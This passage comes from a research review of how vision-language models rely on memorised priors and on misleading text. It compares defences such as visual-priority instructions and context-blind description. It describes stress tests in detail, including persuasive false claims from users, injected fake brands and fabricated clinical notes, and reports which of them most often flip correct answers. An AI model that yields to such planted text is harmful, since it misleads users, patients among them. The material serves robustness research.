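| The answer from the image or sentence, both times | 31.0% | 30.5% |

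In about 85% of the examples with images, the instruction did not change which answer ranked first, though it may have shifted the probabilities. This would explain why image-only instructions have so little effect in the other two studies, although Li and colleagues' models are smaller than most of those tested there.

The table also contains the best argument in this literature for describing the image first. When told to rely on the evidence, the models followed a sentence 73.9% of the time and an image only 45.7% of the time. A correct description puts a fact from the image into a sentence, which the model should then be more likely to use when it answers. Li and colleagues caution that their sentences state the unusual fact outright, so the text results are an upper bound. The locate-then-count results suggest that a model writing its own description would usually state the wrong number,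 at least for legs.

Training had a much larger effect than instructions. After Li and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the questions about place and time, the success rate over all five kinds of question rose from 14.7% to 52.7%. They also found a single direction in the models' internal vectors that affects how much the models rely on the image rather than memory. Adjusting it, with no instruction in the prompt, gave a success rate of 37.7%. Users who can only write prompts cannot use either method.

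### Is the evidence missing or unused?

A model might say that a five-legged puma has four legs because information about the fifth leg was lost before it reached the language model, or because that information reached the language model but didn't determine the answer. A prompt might help in the second case, but it can't restore information that was lost.

Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell four-legged from five-legged mammals using only the internal vectors of LLaVA-OneVision, a small open model. The probe was right 95.26% of the time with the vision encoder's output, 91.24% after the projector and 89.08% at the last layer of the language model. The model's own answers were right 49.71% of the time, about chance, and it answered "four" for 99.43% of the five-legged animals.

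This is suggestive, but a probe can extract information that the model cannot. This one was trained on about 5,600 labelled images, and it could have learned to detect traces left by the image editor instead of the number of legs. Vo and colleagues also ran a control with plain rectangles, for which there is no memorised number. The probe distinguished four rectangles from five 99.42% of the time, compared with 65.52% for the model. So the model has trouble using what it encodes even without a competing memory, and the animals make that trouble worse.

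Li and colleagues tested this differently, by training a decoder to redraw pictures from the image tokens at the last layer of three frozen models. The decoder was trained only on ordinary photographs, so it could not have learned to draw extra legs. Given the tokens for Vo and colleagues' altered animals, it drew the altered number of legs in 93.4–97.8% of cases, according to two annotators' counts. The models themselves almost never answer correctly when asked to count these animals' legs.

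This result is strong evidence that the vision encoder preserves the layout of all five legs. But a decoder can redraw five legs without counting them, so the experiment leaves open whether the model counted five and then answered "four" or never counted at all. The second possibility is more hopeful for someone writing a prompt, because the prompt can ask the model to count the legs.

Alzahrani and colleagues found weaker evidence for the same conclusion. When models answered correctly about an altered image, they placed more attention (the weight a token gets when the model computes its output) on the parts in question, by 35.2% in Qwen3-VL-8B and 19.6% in Gemma-3-4B. Artificially raising that attention improved average accuracy across 14 open models by only 3.3 points, even though the researchers picked the best of twelve settings for each model. Blurring everything except the parts to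 be counted, which makes the subject harder to recognise, improved it by 4.3 points, the same as the written warning. If inattention or quick recognition fully explained the errors, these interventions should have improved accuracy far more.

This doesn't apply to every detail. All three studies concentrate on things large enough for a person to see at a glance, and Li and colleagues chose coarse attributes for that reason. The models Vo and colleagues tested scored 17.57% on shoe logos but 0.44% on car logos, which take up much less of the picture. The encoder may well lose the evidence for details that small, and then neither an instruction nor a description can help.

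### Examples instead of instructions

A prompt can also show the model what to do. In-context learning places solved examples, each with an image, a question and the right answer, before the real question, without changing the model's parameters. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used it in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* to find out how many of these failures come from memory and how many from missing skill.

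The five tasks were counting an animal's legs, naming its colour, naming the shape of a traffic sign, judging which way an object faces, and judging where it is relative to another. The main set had 650 images that match expectations and 510 that conflict with them. The examples were balanced across the possible answers, so a model couldn't gain by repeating the most common one. Where possible, half the examples were ordinary and half were altered.

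Sixteen examples raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL 235B on the conflicting images by 27.2 points and that of the 32B version by 15.1 points. On ordinary images, the 235B version gained 2.9 points and the 32B version lost 1.6. This suggests that the examples did more than teach the answer format, which should have raised accuracy on both kinds of image. Models of around 30 billion parameters from five families improved by 9.7 to 30.3 points over the whole set. The 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3-VL gained less, and the 8B version got 11.5 points worse at judging the direction of objects in conflicting images.

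Wang and colleagues treat the model as mixing different ways of reaching an answer, and examples as changing the mixture. A simplified version with two ways, recalling and looking, explains most of their results. Let w be the probability that the model answers by looking, and c the probability that it gets the answer right when it does. Recall is always wrong on a conflicting image and always right on an ordinary one, so:

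accuracy on conflicting images = w·c

accuracy on ordinary images = w·c + (1 − w)

Suppose that examples raise w from 0.3 to 0.7 and leave c alone. The results then depend heavily on the model's skill:

| Skill at the task (c) | Conflicting images | Ordinary images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 27% → 63% | 97% → 93% |
| 0.3 | 9% → 21% | 79% → 51% |

These numbers are invented, but Wang and colleagues' counting results show the same pattern. Sixteen examples raised accuracy on animals with an abnormal number of legs by 32.6 points in the 32B model and 29.4 in the 235B model, and lowered it on normal animals by 7.0 and 6.3 points. The gains were smaller for animals with four or five legs than for those with fewer. When the models counted 8 to 16 plain shapes, a hard task that they can't answer from memory, the examples raised accuracy for some numbers and lowered it for others, including 10 and 15.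 The examples make the model rely on the image more often, but don't improve its ability to count what is there.

The loss on normal animals matters in practice because most animals are normal. The examples raise accuracy by 32.6 points on unusual images and lower it by 7.0 on ordinary ones, so they improve overall accuracy only if more than about 18% of the images are unusual. Few collections of photographs come close to that share. The examples may still be worth using for inspection work, where the unusual cases are the ones that matter. On the other tasks, they reduce accuracy on ordinary images by less, and they don't reduce it for the 235B model.

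Experiments on the models' internals support this account. With the examples in the prompt, Qwen3-VL and Gemma-4 models attended less to image tokens associated with the animal's identity and more to those associated with its legs. When Wang and colleagues blocked the identity tokens without giving any examples, Gemma-4 31B's counting accuracy rose from 40.9% to 58.8%, more than when they blocked the same number of random tokens.

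### What this means for prompts without examples

These studies used different images and models, so the 15 or 27 points from examples can't be compared directly with the two to four from instructions. Vo and colleagues tried both on the same animals, so their appendix allows a small direct comparison. Their examples were one normal animal and one with five legs, each labelled. In the strongest version, the labels were also marked as verified, and the prompt included a hint that the animal in the question had an unusual number of legs.

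| Prompt | GPT-4.1: correct | GPT-4.1: usual number | o4-mini: correct | o4-mini: usual number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 9.52% | 79.67% | 0.18% | 97.25% |
| Locate each leg, then count | 10.62% | 82.78% | 0.00% | 94.51% |
| Two labelled examples | 25.27% | 70.70% | 1.84% | 80.51% |
| Examples, verified labels and hint | 60.81% | 30.40% | 8.30% | 13.04% |

In their main text, Vo and colleagues conclude that examples don't help. This holds for o4-mini, whose responses sometimes included doubts about whether the labels were right, but two examples helped GPT-4.1 far more than the instruction to locate and count did. The 60.81% is harder to interpret, because a user who could write that hint would already know the usual answer was wrong. Also, three-quarters of the test animals have five legs, so a model could score about 75% by repeating the number from the altered example.

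In the last row for o4-mini, the hint almost eliminated the memorised answer, but 79% of the replies were some other wrong number. The model had stopped giving the remembered number but still wasn't reading the number of legs from the image. An instruction to disregard prior knowledge covers only the first step, and for many models that evidently isn't enough.

It isn't clear why examples should work better than instructions. The model can learn from Wang and colleagues' examples that odd images are common, but Alzahrani and colleagues' warning conveys much the same thing in words and gained only 4.3 points. Examples also show which part of the picture decides the answer, whereas a general instruction to use the image doesn't. If this is why examples work better, a prompt without them should do better when it names the feature to inspect, though the failure of locate-then-count is a strong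 reason not to expect much from that alone.

Examples also have drawbacks. Sixteen images take up a good deal of the context and slow the model down, and someone has to choose examples that match the task, which is possible for a fixed inspection job but awkward for open questions. A user can first run a version of Vo and colleagues' rectangle test, asking the model to count the same number of plain shapes. If it can count five rectangles but says the five-legged puma has four legs, memory is the likely cause and examples are worth trying. If it can't count the rectangles either, rewording the prompt is unlikely to help.

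## Does telling the model to trust the image protect it from misleading text?

Instructions to use only the image do little to counter a memorised prior. They might work better against misleading text, because that text is in the prompt and an instruction can refer to it. The simplest defence adds a sentence or two to a joint prompt and asks for no description. This adds almost no computation, so a prompt that makes the model write a description or list evidence has to do clearly better to justify the extra work.

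These added sentences are of three kinds. A warning tells the model that the text may be wrong. An image reminder tells it to look carefully at the image, or calls the image the main evidence. Only a visual-priority instruction tells it to follow the image when image and text disagree. Many prompts combine these kinds, but each seems to have a different effect.

### False assumptions in the question

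*How Easy is It to Fool Your Multimodal LLMs?* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reported early and often encouraging results on MAD-Bench, a benchmark it introduced with 1,000 questions that each assume something false about an image. LLaVA-1.5, for example, correctly said that a picture contained no cat, but described one when asked what colour the cat was. GPT-4o judged whether each response had accepted the false assumption, and agreed with human judges on 98% of a sample of 500.

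Qian and colleagues then put a long paragraph before each question, telling the model to analyse the image, check whether details in the question such as number, colour and setting matched it, and point out any inconsistency.

| Model | All questions: before → after | Counting questions: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-Llama3-V2.5 | 18.7% → 82.3% | 31.3% → 16.7% |
| Phi-3-vision | 28.1% → 51.5% | 59.4% → 53.6% |
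| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 49.7% → 68.2% | 68.8% → 45.2% |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 46.5% → 60.6% | 40.6% → 44.8% |
| GPT-4V | 82.8% → 92.2% | 51.6% → 41.4% |

The gains are large, but the prompt paragraph goes well beyond a warning. It includes instructions to analyse the image and check for consistency, so it resembles the structured prompts that a plain warning is supposed to be compared with. Every question also contained a false assumption, so a model that objected to everything would have scored 100%. The overall figure mostly reflects the 778 questions about absent objects. Four of the five models got worse at counting, but there were only 32 counting questions, so LLaVA-NeXT's fall amounts to about eight answers.

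### Adding a reminder to a warning

Deng and colleagues came closer to testing a single sentence. They put a one-sentence warning before every supplied text to alert the model to possible errors, but still found what they called blind faith in text. Even with the warning, corrupted text cut LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy on everyday photographs from 79.5% to 28.7%. They didn't run the same test without the warning, so it may still have prevented some errors.

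In one of their tasks, the model had to name the brand behind a webpage from a screenshot and the page's text, into which the researchers had inserted an invented brand. The prompt called the screenshot the primary information and warned that the text might contain noise or attacks. Molmo-7B's accuracy still fell from 87.4% with the screenshot alone to 41.4%, while GPT-4o's stayed at about 89%, which suggests that models given the same warning can differ widely in how well they resist misleading text.

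Deng and colleagues then added the reminder "Please focus on the image to answer the question" and tested two open models with corrupted and matching text.

| Model and task | Corrupted text: before → after | Matching text: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B, photographs | 28.7% → 34.3% | 92.3% → 92.3% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B, documents | 10.0% → 9.8% | 90.8% → 88.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B, mathematics | 19.7% → 21.8% | 74.8% → 70.6% |
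| Qwen2-VL-7B, photographs | 50.8% → 54.8% | 92.8% → 92.6% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, documents | 57.5% → 57.8% | 95.1% → 94.7% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, mathematics | 28.9% → 29.3% | 77.8% → 78.1% |

Telling the model to trust the image helped by four to six points on photographs and by about two points or less elsewhere. On mathematics, LLaVA-NeXT gained 2.1 points with corrupted text but lost 4.2 with matching text, so the instruction lowers its overall score unless most of the text is wrong.

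On the webpages, the reminder to trust the image lowered LLaVA-NeXT's average accuracy from 52.1% to 47.4%, mostly because of pages with corrupted or irrelevant text. The published average without the reminder is 46.4%, which would make the change a slight gain, but the three accuracies behind that figure average 52.1%. Qwen2-VL improved on the same task, mainly because irrelevant text distracted it less.

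In another comparison, such instructions had little effect. Deng and colleagues told Qwen2-VL to focus on the text in one run and on the image in another. Among cases where the text and image conflicted and the model gave one of their two answers, it chose the text's answer 16.8% of the time when told to focus on the text and 14.2% when told to focus on the image, a difference of 2.6 percentage points.

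Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples had a far greater effect. On photographs with corrupted text, it raised LLaVA-NeXT to 71.3% and Qwen2-VL to 82.7%. Both models lost about five points with matching text, so the training also made them somewhat less likely to use accurate text. Input order mattered too, at least in Phi-3.5, which relied more on the text when it came before the image. Putting the image first takes no extra work, but a result from one model is weak evidence that it helps in general.

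### A user who argues

Users can argue for a false claim, whereas captions and retrieved passages only state it. In *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) built the ConText-VQA dataset to test how such arguments affect VLMs. They took 2,000 multiple-choice questions about photographs and kept the 920 that all eleven of their VLMs answered correctly. For each question, they chose the wrong option most plausible to the models and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write messages arguing for it.

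The messages came in four styles. In one photograph the highest bird is flying, and the messages claim that it is sitting. The repetition message only repeats this claim. The logical appeal cites the bird's folded wings and the lack of motion blur. The credibility appeal is written as if by a data scientist with image-analysis tools, and the emotional appeal describes the bird's tranquillity.

Every model started at 100% accuracy, so the switch-to-wrong rate is 100% minus the accuracy after the message. One message reduced mean accuracy to 51.7%. Mean accuracy was lowest after logical appeals (43.5%) and highest after emotional ones (61.5%), with repetition and credibility appeals at about 51%. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash had opposite weaknesses. GPT-4o kept 79.6% of its answers after logical appeals but only 26.4% after repetition, whereas Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 10.5% after logical appeals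 and 59.3% after repetition. Zhang and colleagues had switched off the models' reasoning modes and required answers in a strict format, which left the models little room to examine the argument.

Zhang and colleagues then added a sentence to the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, and reran the first round on four proprietary models. The sentence told the model to examine the image carefully and "ensure your answer is consistent with what you actually see". They call this an alarm against malicious input, but it is really a reminder to look at the image, because it doesn't mention the user's message or the possibility of a false claim.

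| Model | Repetition | Logical | Credibility | Emotional | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.3% → 69.4% | 90.7% → 91.8% | 93.8% → 98.9% | 91.6% → 95.7% | 84.6% → 89.0% |
| GPT-4o | 26.4% → 31.9% | 79.6% → 86.8% | 86.3% → 88.0% | 87.4% → 91.5% | 69.9% → 74.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.3% → 71.2% | 10.5% → 15.5% | 16.6% → 23.5% | 23.3% → 33.6% | 27.4% → 36.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.9% → 33.2% | 14.0% → 18.2% | 16.7% → 20.3% | 17.5% → 20.9% | 16.3% → 22.9% |

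All sixteen scores improved, with average gains of 4.4 to 8.6 points. Each score comes from a single run, and the smallest gain (1.1 points) represents only about ten questions, but it is unlikely that all sixteen improved by chance.

The largest gain was GPT-4o-mini's 16.3 points against repetition. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a simple reminder counters bare repetition well because repetition offers no argument. Gemini 2.5 Flash's gain of 11.9 points fits this explanation. GPT-4o fits it less well, since it gained more against logical appeals than against repetition. Even with the reminder, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered only 15.5% of the questions correctly after a logical appeal.

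They also observe that weaker models tended to gain more. This is partly because those models had more answers to recover. As a share of switches prevented, the reminder was least effective for the models that switched most often. It prevented 29% of switches for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 16% for GPT-4o, 12% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 8% for GPT-4o-mini.

The test has two gaps that matter for real use. All the messages were false, so the test cannot show whether the reminder also makes models reject valid corrections. Zhang and colleagues also report the reminder's effect only for the first message. Without the reminder, continued persuasion over four rounds lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 84.6% to 79.4% and GPT-4o-mini's from 16.3% to 12.0%.

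### Misleading clinical documents

Medical text can mislead without making an argument, because it looks like routine paperwork. For *MC-CXR*, Lee and colleagues had a radiologist confirm one finding in each of 240 chest X-rays and choose a second, plausible finding that was absent. The radiologist then rewrote three documents to imply the absent finding: the stated reason for the examination, the report on an earlier X-ray, and a preliminary note on the current one. The rewrites kept details such as location and severity. Together with accurate versions and some visual material, these documents made up 2,522 test items. Ten VLMs answered each item with a single letter.

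| Document | Switch-to-wrong rate, accurate version | Switch-to-wrong rate, misleading version | Switches to the finding that the misleading version implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for examination | 31.3% | 45.6% | 64.2% |
| Earlier report | 28.1% | 60.9% | 64.7% |
| Preliminary note | 13.3% | 78.1% | 85.3% |

The difference between the first two columns roughly measures the harm done by the false content. It is about 14 points for the reason for examination, 33 for the earlier report and 65 for the preliminary note. The accurate version of the note is unusually helpful because the radiologist prepared it from the actual report on the current X-ray. With twelve possible answers, a random wrong answer would match the implied finding about 9% of the time, so the text clearly influenced the models' answers.

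Training on medical data didn't prevent this. Accuracy for the two medical models fell from 33.8% with the image alone to 16.3% with misleading notes, a larger drop than the average for either the general open models or the proprietary ones. Some of the "correct" answers are open to dispute, as a second radiologist who reviewed 51 cases confirmed the target finding in 43, was unsure about 6 and had concerns about 2.

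### Three instructions for GPT-5.5

Lee and colleagues also ran a small pilot that tested an image reminder and a visual-priority instruction separately. They took the 73 cases that GPT-5.5 had answered correctly from the image alone and changed only the system prompt. The baseline prompt told the model to answer directly. The reminder told it that the current image was the primary evidence. The visual-priority instruction told it to prefer the image when the context disagreed with it.

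| Instruction | Switched by misleading earlier reports | Switched by misleading preliminary notes |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 40 of 73 (54.8%) | 56 of 73 (76.7%) |
| Image reminder | 42 of 73 (57.5%) | 55 of 73 (75.3%) |
| Visual-priority instruction | 27 of 73 (37.0%) | 30 of 73 (41.1%) |

The reminder made no clear difference. The visual-priority instruction reduced the switch-to-wrong rate by 17.8 points for reports (95% confidence interval 8.2 to 28.8) and 35.6 points for notes (24.7 to 46.6). These reductions are much larger than the effects of the reminders in the other studies, though the model still changed about two in five of its correct answers.

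GPT-5.5's provider offers no fixed version of the model, and when Lee and colleagues reran the original prompt, 5 predictions with reports and 8 with notes changed. The reminder shifted the totals by two cases and one case, well within this run-to-run variation, while the visual-priority instruction shifted them by 13 and 26.

Lee and colleagues make cautious claims about their pilot, which covers one model and two kinds of misleading text. GPT-5.5 got only 30.4% of the X-rays right from the image alone, so some of the 73 correct answers were probably lucky guesses. The pilot shows that the visual-priority instruction can reduce the influence of false text. But the accurate documents weren't rerun under the new instructions, so the pilot can't show whether the model became better at deciding when to use text or just used less of it.

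### Why mentioning disagreement might help

Lee and colleagues don't explain why the two instructions performed so differently. One small pilot isn't enough to establish the reason, so any explanation is interpretation for now.

Calling the image "primary" may not tell the model to reject anything. A radiologist who regards the X-ray as the main evidence still reads the notes, and may let a confidently worded note settle a doubtful case. The weighted sum that Barua and colleagues fitted shows how this could happen. Suppose the text contributes 4 in favour of its answer, the image contributes −1, and there is no prior. Doubling the image's weight changes the sum from 3 to 2, which still favours the text's answer. A rule to follow the image whenever the two disagree would remove the text's contribution in such a case, however strong it was.

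This would also explain why reminders did somewhat better on ConText-VQA, where every model could answer every question from the photograph. Getting a model to give slightly more weight to visual evidence can help more when that evidence is strong. GPT-5.5's low accuracy on X-rays suggests that it had weak visual evidence to begin with.

The visual-priority instruction may instead work as a general warning. Because it mentions disagreement, it implies that the documents may be wrong, and the model may discount all of them. The models Deng and colleagues tested followed false text despite a warning, which counts against this explanation, but those models were older and mostly smaller. A better test would pair accurate notes with X-rays that the model finds unclear. A model that compares the sources should still use these notes, because nothing in the image clearly contradicts them, while one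 that discounts all text should gain little from them.

Wording may also matter, and the pilot tried only one version of each instruction. Lai and Huang wrote several for their 998-case study. One states that the context may be entirely fabricated, and another tells the model to ignore the whole context if any part conflicts with the image. The second would make the model discard a useful report because of a single mistake.

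### The cost of always following the image

A model told to trust the image over the text can only compare the text with its own interpretation of the image. If it misreads an X-ray and an accurate note contradicts that reading, the instruction makes the model more likely to keep its misreading. How much this matters depends on how often the text is wrong.

Let a be the model's accuracy from the image alone, g its accuracy with accurate text and b its accuracy with misleading text, where b is lower than a and a is lower than g. Suppose that an instruction worked so well that the model always gave its image-only answer. It would gain a − b on every misleading text and lose g − a on every accurate one. If m is the share of texts that mislead, the instruction improves overall accuracy only when

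m > (g − a) / (g − b)

The published accuracies from Lee and colleagues and from Deng and colleagues give very different thresholds:

| Model and text | Image alone (a) | Accurate text (g) | Misleading text (b) | Share that must mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, preliminary notes | 30.4% | 70.8% | 10.8% | 67% |
| GPT-5.5, earlier reports | 30.4% | 41.2% | 15.4% | 42% |
| GPT-4o, text about photographs | 78.4% | 89.3% | 70.8% | 59% |
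| LLaVA-NeXT-7B, text about photographs | 79.5% | 92.3% | 28.7% | 20% |

Following the image strictly would hurt GPT-5.5 unless about two-thirds of the notes were misleading, because it reads X-rays poorly and benefits greatly from an accurate note. LLaVA-NeXT reads photographs well but follows false text readily, so the same policy would help once a fifth of the texts were wrong. GPT-4o reads the photographs nearly as well, but it would benefit less from the policy because it already resists most false text.

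The accurate notes and Deng and colleagues' matching text were more helpful than most real text, so less informative text would lower the thresholds. Real instructions change only some of a model's answers, so the gains and losses would be smaller. Someone with a few hundred labelled cases can measure a, g and b directly, then rerun the accurate and misleading texts with the instruction added. Overall accuracy counts all errors equally, but in medicine a missed pneumothorax may matter far more than a false alarm.

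## Does it help to separate the evidence, or to hide the text until the image has been described?

Two longer prompts do more than tell the model to trust the image. Evidence separation has the model list what the image shows and what the text claims, while context-blind description hides the text until a later arbitration call. Lai and Huang tested both alongside simpler prompts in their 998-case study. On unusual images with a false text, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 7.9% with a joint prompt, 73.5% with evidence separation, and 84.2% with context-blind description and arbitration. These gains are large, but some of the improvement probably comes from how the study worded its questions.

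### Images, questions and texts

Half of the images are ordinary pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The other 499 come from WHOOPS!, a set of synthetic images that violate expectations, introduced in *Breaking Common Sense* (2023). WHOOPS! has 500 images, according to *Compositional Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Large Multimodal Models* (2023), so Lai and Huang used nearly all of it. One of them shows a candle burning inside a tightly sealed jar. To see what is wrong with it, a viewer has to know that a flame needs oxygen, as *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (2025) points out.

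For each unusual image, Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote a question, a short answer based on the image, and three one-sentence texts. The false text confidently describes the ordinary scene a person might expect, the accurate text describes the unusual scene, and the irrelevant text is about something else. In one item, the question is about a sweetener for coffee, the image shows salt, and the false text mentions sugar. With the joint prompt, GPT-5.1 answered "sugar", which counted as wrong.

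Another model, GPT-4o-mini, compared each response with the image-based answer. It gave 1 for a match, 0 for a wrong answer, and 0.5 for a response that didn't commit to an answer. The accuracies seem to include these half points, since 7.9% of 499 is about 39.5. A human check of 200 of GPT-5.1's responses to false texts agreed with GPT-4o-mini 99.5% of the time.

The joint prompt gave GPT-5.1 the image, text and question together, with an instruction to prioritise the visual evidence if the image and text conflicted. The 7.9% is therefore the score with a mild version of the simplest defence already in place.

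### How the text stays hidden

Lai and Huang call their method System-2 Visual Arbitration, or S2VA. The first call produces the context-blind description D, which they call the witness report W. The prompt tells the model to act as a "Blind Visual Witness", describe the image objectively with the question in mind, and report only what it sees. The model also returns a confidence h between 0 and 1, which it should lower if the image is blurred, dark or obscured.

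The second call receives the question, the supplied text, the description and the confidence, but not the image:

A = VLM(Q, C, D, h)

The prompt for this call includes rules for conflicts between the description and the text. If the confidence h is above 0.7, the model should follow the description. It may fall back on the text only if h is below 0.4 or the relevant part is described as not visible. The rules don't cover values of h between 0.4 and 0.7. The model estimates h itself, no program checks it against the thresholds, and the second call runs every time.

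Suppose an image shows a bowl of soup with a fork, and the false text describes someone eating soup with a spoon. The first call might return "a fork is resting in a bowl of soup" with a confidence of 0.95. The second call then receives this description and the false text, which disagree, along with a rule to follow the description.

Passing on the description instead of the image loses anything the first call missed, but it may also help. Li and colleagues found that models followed an odd fact more readily when a sentence stated it than when an image showed it. They measured how often models obeyed both the instruction to use the evidence and the instruction to ignore it. The gap between text and images on this measure grew with model size in all three families, and in Qwen3.5 it was 18.0 points for the 4B version and 55.8 for the 9B version. But turning the image into text can't be enough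 by itself, because one of the prompts that did this for GPT-5.1 scored only 11.8%.

### From 7.9% to 84.2%

The following scores are all for GPT-5.1 on the 499 unusual images with the original false texts.

| Prompt | Calls | What the model has to do | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint prompt | 1 | Answer from image and text, preferring the image if they conflict | 7.9% |
| Describe-then-answer, two calls | 2 | Describe the image, then answer from the description and text, using its best judgement about conflicts | 11.8% |
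| Describe-then-answer, one call | 1 | Describe the image, then answer from the description and text, resolving conflicts explicitly | 24.5% |
| Verification | 2 | Check a draft against the image and revise the answer for this specific image | 43.9% |
| Warning about fabricated text | 1 | Answer for this specific image, rejecting the text if it conflicts | 48.5% |
| Context-blind description alone | 1 | Describe the image without seeing the text; the description counts as the answer | 49.7% |
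| Visual-priority instruction | 1 | Answer for this specific image, preferring it to text that may be misleading | 50.5% |
| Ignore-context instruction | 1 | Inspect the image and ignore all the text if any part conflicts | 57.3% |
| Description that sees the text, then arbitration | 2 | Describe the image with the text available, then apply S2VA's second prompt | 63.7% |
| Evidence separation | 1 | List the visual evidence and the text's claims, state any conflict, then answer for this specific image | 73.5% |
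| S2VA | 2 | Describe the image without seeing the text, then arbitrate | 84.2% |

With 499 images, scores near the middle of the table have a margin of error of about four points either way, so the order of the three prompts around 50% could be due to chance. The larger differences are too big to be chance, but most neighbouring prompts in the table differ in several ways at once, which makes it hard to tell which change affected the score.

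Comparing two of the two-call prompts comes close to isolating the effect of S2VA's instructions. Two-call describe-then-answer scored 11.8%, and the prompt that includes the text in the description call scored 63.7%. In both, the final call has the description and the text but no image. The 51.9-point difference comes from the wording of the two calls, including the rules for resolving conflicts. Having a second call gained only 3.9 points over the joint prompt.

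This comparison assumes that the first call in two-call describe-then-answer also saw the text. Lai and Huang call this method a control for an extra call "without isolation", which suggests the first call did see the text, but their list of prompts gives only the second call's wording. If the first call did not see the text, hiding it from the describing step achieved very little by itself, and the instructions account for nearly all of S2VA's advantage.

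### What hiding the text contributed

The last comparison comes closest to measuring the effect of hiding the text. Both versions use two calls and the same arbitration prompt, but only one includes the text in the call that describes the image. Accuracy was 63.7% with the text visible and 84.2% with it hidden, a difference of 20.5 percentage points.

However, the two describing prompts differ in more than whether they include the text. The prompt with the text tells the model that the text may contain important information about the image, and to use it to identify objects if helpful. The other prompt tells the model to be objective and report only what it sees. So the model given the false text was also encouraged to rely on it. A neutral prompt would probably have reduced the text's influence on the description, making the effect of hiding the text smaller than 20.5 points.

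A better test would give both versions the same instructions and include the text in only one of them. This would also be closer to the choice a developer faces, since a developer who suspects the text is unreliable is unlikely to recommend it to the model.

Arbitration made a larger difference than hiding the text, at least by the judge's marks. Lai and Huang scored the context-blind descriptions as answers, and the descriptions got 49.7%. After arbitration, the score was 34.5 points higher (95% confidence interval 29.9 to 39.1). It rose on 185 images, fell on 13 and stayed the same on 301.

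This result seems strange at first because the second call couldn't see the image, and the only new information it received was a false sentence. Most of the 185 descriptions must therefore have contained the answer, or enough to work it out, even though the judge hadn't accepted them. For example, a description might mention a fork without clearly giving it as the answer to a question about utensils, and might also mention a spoon as the usual choice. The arbitration turns such a description into one short answer. Lai and Huang say they can't tell how much of the gain comes from this and how much from weighing the description against the text.

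The 49.7% is therefore a poor estimate of how often GPT-5.1 detected the relevant detail. S2VA's 84.2% suggests that the model detected it in most of the images. Developers who use context-blind description should use a second call to extract the answer, even when there is no text to compare it with.

### Listing the evidence in one call

Evidence separation keeps the image, the text and the question available throughout. In the soup example, the model might write that the image shows a fork, that the text describes the person using a spoon, and that these conflict. It then has to answer for the specific image, giving priority to the visual evidence. Its statement of the conflict is already in the context when it generates the answer.

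Evidence separation scored 65.6 points more than the joint prompt and 23.0 points more than the visual-priority instruction. The second comparison is fairer because both prompts tell the model to prefer the image and ask about this specific image. The 23.0-point difference is therefore a better estimate of what the lists and the statement of the conflict add. It isn't exact, because the visual-priority instruction also asks for a direct and concise answer, which leaves the model less room to examine the evidence.

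Evidence separation also scored 49 points more than one-call describe-then-answer. In both, the model writes down visual details first and can still see the text. But evidence separation adds a list of the text's claims, a statement about conflict, a preference for the image and a request to answer for that image, any of which could contribute to the difference. The describe-then-answer prompt includes an instruction to resolve a conflict but doesn't specify which source to prefer, so its low score doesn't show that describing is useless. It still scored 16.6 points more than the joint prompt, which does specify a preference for the image.

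A model can correctly describe a conflict between image and text and still give the text's answer. *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* (Ahmed, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) reports many such cases in four open models with at most eight billion parameters. The models answered yes/no questions about medical scans. After a correct answer, a scripted user attached a fabricated prescription with the opposite answer and argued for that answer for up to ten turns.

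In 915 of 3,232 conversations with the prescription, a model rejected the document and kept its correct answer. In 362 of those 915 (40%), it later switched to the document's answer. The share was 77% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 11% for Qwen3-VL-8B. Some replies rejected the document while adopting its answer, as in 116 of the 715 conversations in which Qwen2.5-VL-7B switched. In a separate run, where the system prompt disclosed that the documents were synthetic, Qwen3-VL-8B answered "No" to a question about a scan, but its reply then described the prescription's "No" as a fictional placeholder that didn't override the visible kidneys.

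Evidence separation may not fail in the same way. The models in this study had to answer before giving a one-sentence reason, so a rejection in the reason came too late to influence the answer. Evidence separation reverses that order. The models also faced repeated pressure from a user, and Ahmed and colleagues identified rejections with keyword rules that can miss some phrasings. Still, the 40% that gave in later did so with a rejection already in the conversation. A developer using evidence separation should therefore check that the final answer agrees with the listed visual evidence, and not count a statement of conflict alone as a success.

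### A fork, or a spoon?

One of Lai and Huang's questions is "What utensil is typically used to eat soup from a bowl?" The picture shows a fork, and "fork" is the answer marked correct, so a model that reads the question literally will answer "spoon" and be marked wrong. Another question asks which light is usually at the top of a standard vertical traffic signal. The answer marked correct is green, because the picture shows an altered signal.

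These slips are part of a pattern. Gemini's instructions for the unusual images called for questions about what is typically found in the scene, and all eight example questions that Lai and Huang print in full ask what is usual, typical, traditional, frequent or associated with something. Sometimes the literal answer also fits the picture. One question asks about the light display associated with polar regions, and the picture shows an aurora over the Eiffel Tower, so "an aurora" fits both. In the soup and traffic-light questions, however, the judge counts the literal answer as an error.

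The wording doesn't come from WHOOPS!. *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* describes the WHOOPS! questions as straightforward and lacking strong expectations of this kind. The human checks of the judge wouldn't have revealed the problem either, because the checkers decided whether a response matched the designated answer, and "spoon" doesn't match "fork". Lai and Huang acknowledge that nobody independently validated the designated answers.

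Other researchers score such questions the opposite way. In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) showed models images of recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry, and asked either what colour "this" strawberry is or what colour "most" strawberries are. The correct answers are blue and red, respectively. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* does the same with "here" and "usually". By either paper's scoring, "spoon" would be the right answer to the soup question.
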